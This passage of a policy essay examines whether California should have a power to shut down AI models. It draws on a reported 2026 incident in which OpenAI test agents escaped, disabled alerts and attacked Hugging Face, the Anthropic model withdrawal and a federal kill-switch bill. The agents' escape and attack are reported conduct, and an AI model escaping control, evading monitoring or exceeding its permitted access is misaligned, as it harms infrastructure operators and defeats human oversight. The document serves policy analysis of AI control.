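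Speed also matters. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Even spread over the two and a half days that the complaint gives for the whole attack, that would be about 140 actions every half hour. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that the people watching its agents get 30 minutes to check whether a safety alert is real. That is quick for a human team, but it still leaves time for a lot of damage. In July the company was much slower and, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

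If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer cannot switch off the thief's copy. It can shut down its own copies, but that mostly hurts its customers, some of whom may be using the model to find security holes before the thief does. Looking for the hardware is more promising. Running a frontier model at a useful scale takes many specialized chips, so a thief may have to rent them, and a cloud company that recognizes the model can cut the thief off. California could require this of cloud companies that do business in the state, but it could not compel a foreign intelligence service, or a criminal group with its own machines in an uncooperative country.

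Downloaded open weights are the hardest case because thousands of people may lawfully have copies. The developer cannot switch off those copies, which is why SB 1047's drafters limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. California could order businesses in the state to stop offering the model, which would make it somewhat less available, but the state could not recall copies already downloaded. The most important decision about open weights is therefore whether to publish them.

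A shutdown duty could still be useful despite these limits. As far as anyone has reported, the agents in the 2026 break-ins still depended on their developers' copies of the models.

### How Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026

The best evidence about withdrawing a hosted model comes from a national security dispute. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

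The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was removing both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

The government had not ordered a shutdown. Americans could have gone on using the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from foreigners, so it cut everyone off. S&P Global (2026) called this a global "kill switch". Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos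 AI models*). Both models were back on 1 July.

So a large developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening and restore it 19 days later, which is evidence that a kill switch is feasible. But this was a fairly easy test, because Anthropic cooperated despite disagreeing with the order, and nobody has suggested that the models resisted. The company closed access, which is less than a full shutdown. Its announcement did not mention stopping all internal use or any training, and SB 1047 would have required it to be able to do both.

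Outsiders couldn't check the reasons for the order or Anthropic's response to them, since the government had not published the letter or its evidence. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards, and use them for hacking. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, and that the software flaws found that way were minor ones that other companies' models could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis.

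Commerce also stretched its legal powers, citing its authority over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export, because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to treat remote access as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged such letters fairly routine but the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, though the government lifted it within weeks.

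At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Supporters of a California law can fairly say that a public statute with a defined trigger and a judge would be an improvement. Anthropic said it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

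### The cost of switching off a model that people rely on

When the government relaxed its order on Mythos, the first users to regain access included organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Officials evidently thought that denying those organizations the model was worse than letting them use it. A model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers, but an electricity company that loses access to it may be slower to find flaws in its own systems.

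A sudden shutdown can also hurt people when the model does more ordinary work than controlling a ventilator or a power station. If a hospital uses a model to summarize patients' records, its staff would have to go back to reading them in full, perhaps with fewer people than before. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's database when the model stops, some records may exist in two places and others in none.

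Partial measures like the ones GovOps recommended can avoid much of this. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to create a federal shutdown power, also lists slowing a model down and moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

But a company has to build these controls in advance. The June order was aimed only at foreigners, and it became total because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A fallback model also helps only if customers have tried it, since an older model may misread instructions written for a newer one. The older model may also have the same flaw.

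Sometimes a total stop is still the better choice. A developer that doesn't know how many agents have escaped can't be confident that stopping a few of them is enough. Nor can it be confident if agents have been disabling alerts, because it would have incomplete information about which parts of the system are safe. In either case, it makes sense to stop everything and restore essential services one at a time, as the government more or less did with Mythos.

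### Whether a state order would survive in court

The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking away property without due process of law, which normally means a hearing first. GovOps has proposed holding the hearing after the shutdown. The Supreme Court has allowed this in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt a mine at once if it posed an immediate danger to the public. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

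California would have a decent case if it copied that model. Courts generally decide how much procedural protection a company is due by considering what it stands to lose, how likely the official is to be wrong, and how urgent the public interest is. The state's case looks weakest on the likelihood of error. An inspector can see that a mine is about to collapse, but Anthropic and the federal government could not agree on how dangerous one jailbreak was. Written reasons and a hearing within days would help, as would letting customers be heard, since a shutdown could put some of them out of business while the developer survived on its cash reserves.

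A developer could also argue that a model's answers are speech and that a shutdown blocks them before anyone has heard them. The strength of that argument would depend largely on why the state acted. If an AI agent is breaking into a power company's computers, the state is stopping conduct, and a free-speech defense looks weak. If the state objects to a model explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, it is acting because of what the model tells people, and courts examine such restrictions much more strictly. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts.

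xAI has already used free-speech arguments against state AI laws. In its suit over Colorado's AI Act, it claimed that the law compelled speech, discriminated by viewpoint and burdened users' speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It also sued over California's training-data disclosure law. A trial court refused to suspend that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026. These arguments fit disclosure rules better than an off switch, which does not make a company say anything. The reports and published plans that would go with a California shutdown law may therefore be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than the shutdown power.

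The Constitution also gives Congress authority over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily. If California shut down a hosted model, users in other states would lose access too. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling helps California on this issue. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. It rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects in other states.

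The comparison is imperfect because a farmer could keep selling the same pork outside California, while a full shutdown would leave the developer nowhere to sell its model. The state could limit its order to users in California, but that wouldn't stop an agent that attacks over the internet. To defend a full shutdown, the state would probably have to show that the danger to Californians was serious enough to justify cutting off everyone else, and that no narrower step would have worked. This is another reason to write partial measures into the law.

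### What federal officials have done to override state AI laws

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed one that would block a California shutdown power. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that the order does not itself override any of those laws. The task force has to win in court, which the law firm Baker Botts expected to be slow.

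In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, whose AI law was the only one named in the president's order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one. Whatever the legislators' reasons, the administration did not have to win the case to see the law weakened, and California can expect similar pressure.

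In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC responded that the commission has no power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right on the basic point that a president or agency needs authority from Congress.

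Congress could completely change the legal position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have set state AI laws aside for three years. Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown, so California might have kept its power to order a shutdown but lost both the outside tests of whether the shutdown works and the incident reports officials would use to decide when to order one.

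Trahan has since moved toward "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. This approach is now more likely in the House because Democrats take it over in January. It would suit California, but someone would still have to decide what counts as more protective, since a shutdown that cuts off hospitals protects some people and endangers others.

Federal agencies also use these models. States generally can't regulate the federal government's operations, so an order that shut down a model a federal agency depended on would invite a separate legal challenge. A California statute could reduce that risk by exempting federal use wherever the developer could safely keep the model running for it.

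### Suing OpenAI after the attack

California already has a slower way to act, which is to sue. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Both are older areas of law that are not specific to AI. He wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

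The complaint is about more than the break-in. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards when it experimented with models, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also writes that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet weighed these claims.

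A lawsuit has advantages over an emergency order. A judge hears both sides before the company has to change anything permanently. The state can also demand evidence under the court's supervision, which matters because Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. An injunction can also deal with the causes. Turning off the models behind the July attack would not have fixed the badly sealed test environment, and OpenAI could have put its next model there.

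The disadvantage is that nearly four months passed before the state filed. Other states tried something quicker. In August a group including Alabama wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A letter like that can embarrass a company, but it doesn't have the force of a court order.

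An emergency power wouldn't have stopped the July attack either, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. California has good reason to want both an emergency power to stop attacks in progress and lawsuits to change how a company works.

### Who should have the power

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. It would require the largest companies that offer hosted AI to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Roll Call (2026) reported that a company without this capability could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day.

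The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would be denied. Asking would not pause the order. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill offers less due process protection than the mining law the Supreme Court upheld, because the department could leave a request unanswered and the model would stay off.

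The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", a gap that California should avoid because the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A company's lawyers would surely claim that the exclusion still applies after the agents have escaped, though one could argue that the test is no longer structured by then. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the oversight. The bill also doesn't mention training runs.

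The federal bill also requires officials to find that an incident "has occurred" before they give an order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) described a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill's text. GovOps's version could apply earlier, when a catastrophe is imminent, but only after the company has failed to contain the model, a condition the federal bill does not include.

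The argument for leaving shutdown orders to the federal government is strong, because the harm can cross every state border and federal agencies have more of the intelligence needed to judge it. If several states copied California, a developer might answer to several officials, any of whom could turn off its model for the whole country without the others being able to reverse the decision. People in Ohio would lose a service because of an official in another state whom they can't vote out.

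But the federal government hasn't passed a law, and in June it used a power designed for something else, in a letter the public couldn't read. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. So the threat of a shutdown can influence a company without anyone giving an order or a judge reviewing one. A state official could misuse that influence too, especially against a company that had annoyed the governor. Such misuse would be harder under a statute that required published reasons and a prompt hearing.

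California's power would be easiest to defend as a backup, limited to imminent danger and ending when a federal official takes over or a judge declines to confirm the order. The state could then rarely use it, which is reasonable for a power to turn off something that hundreds of millions of people may be using. Lieu and Moran's bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, they would have to introduce it again.
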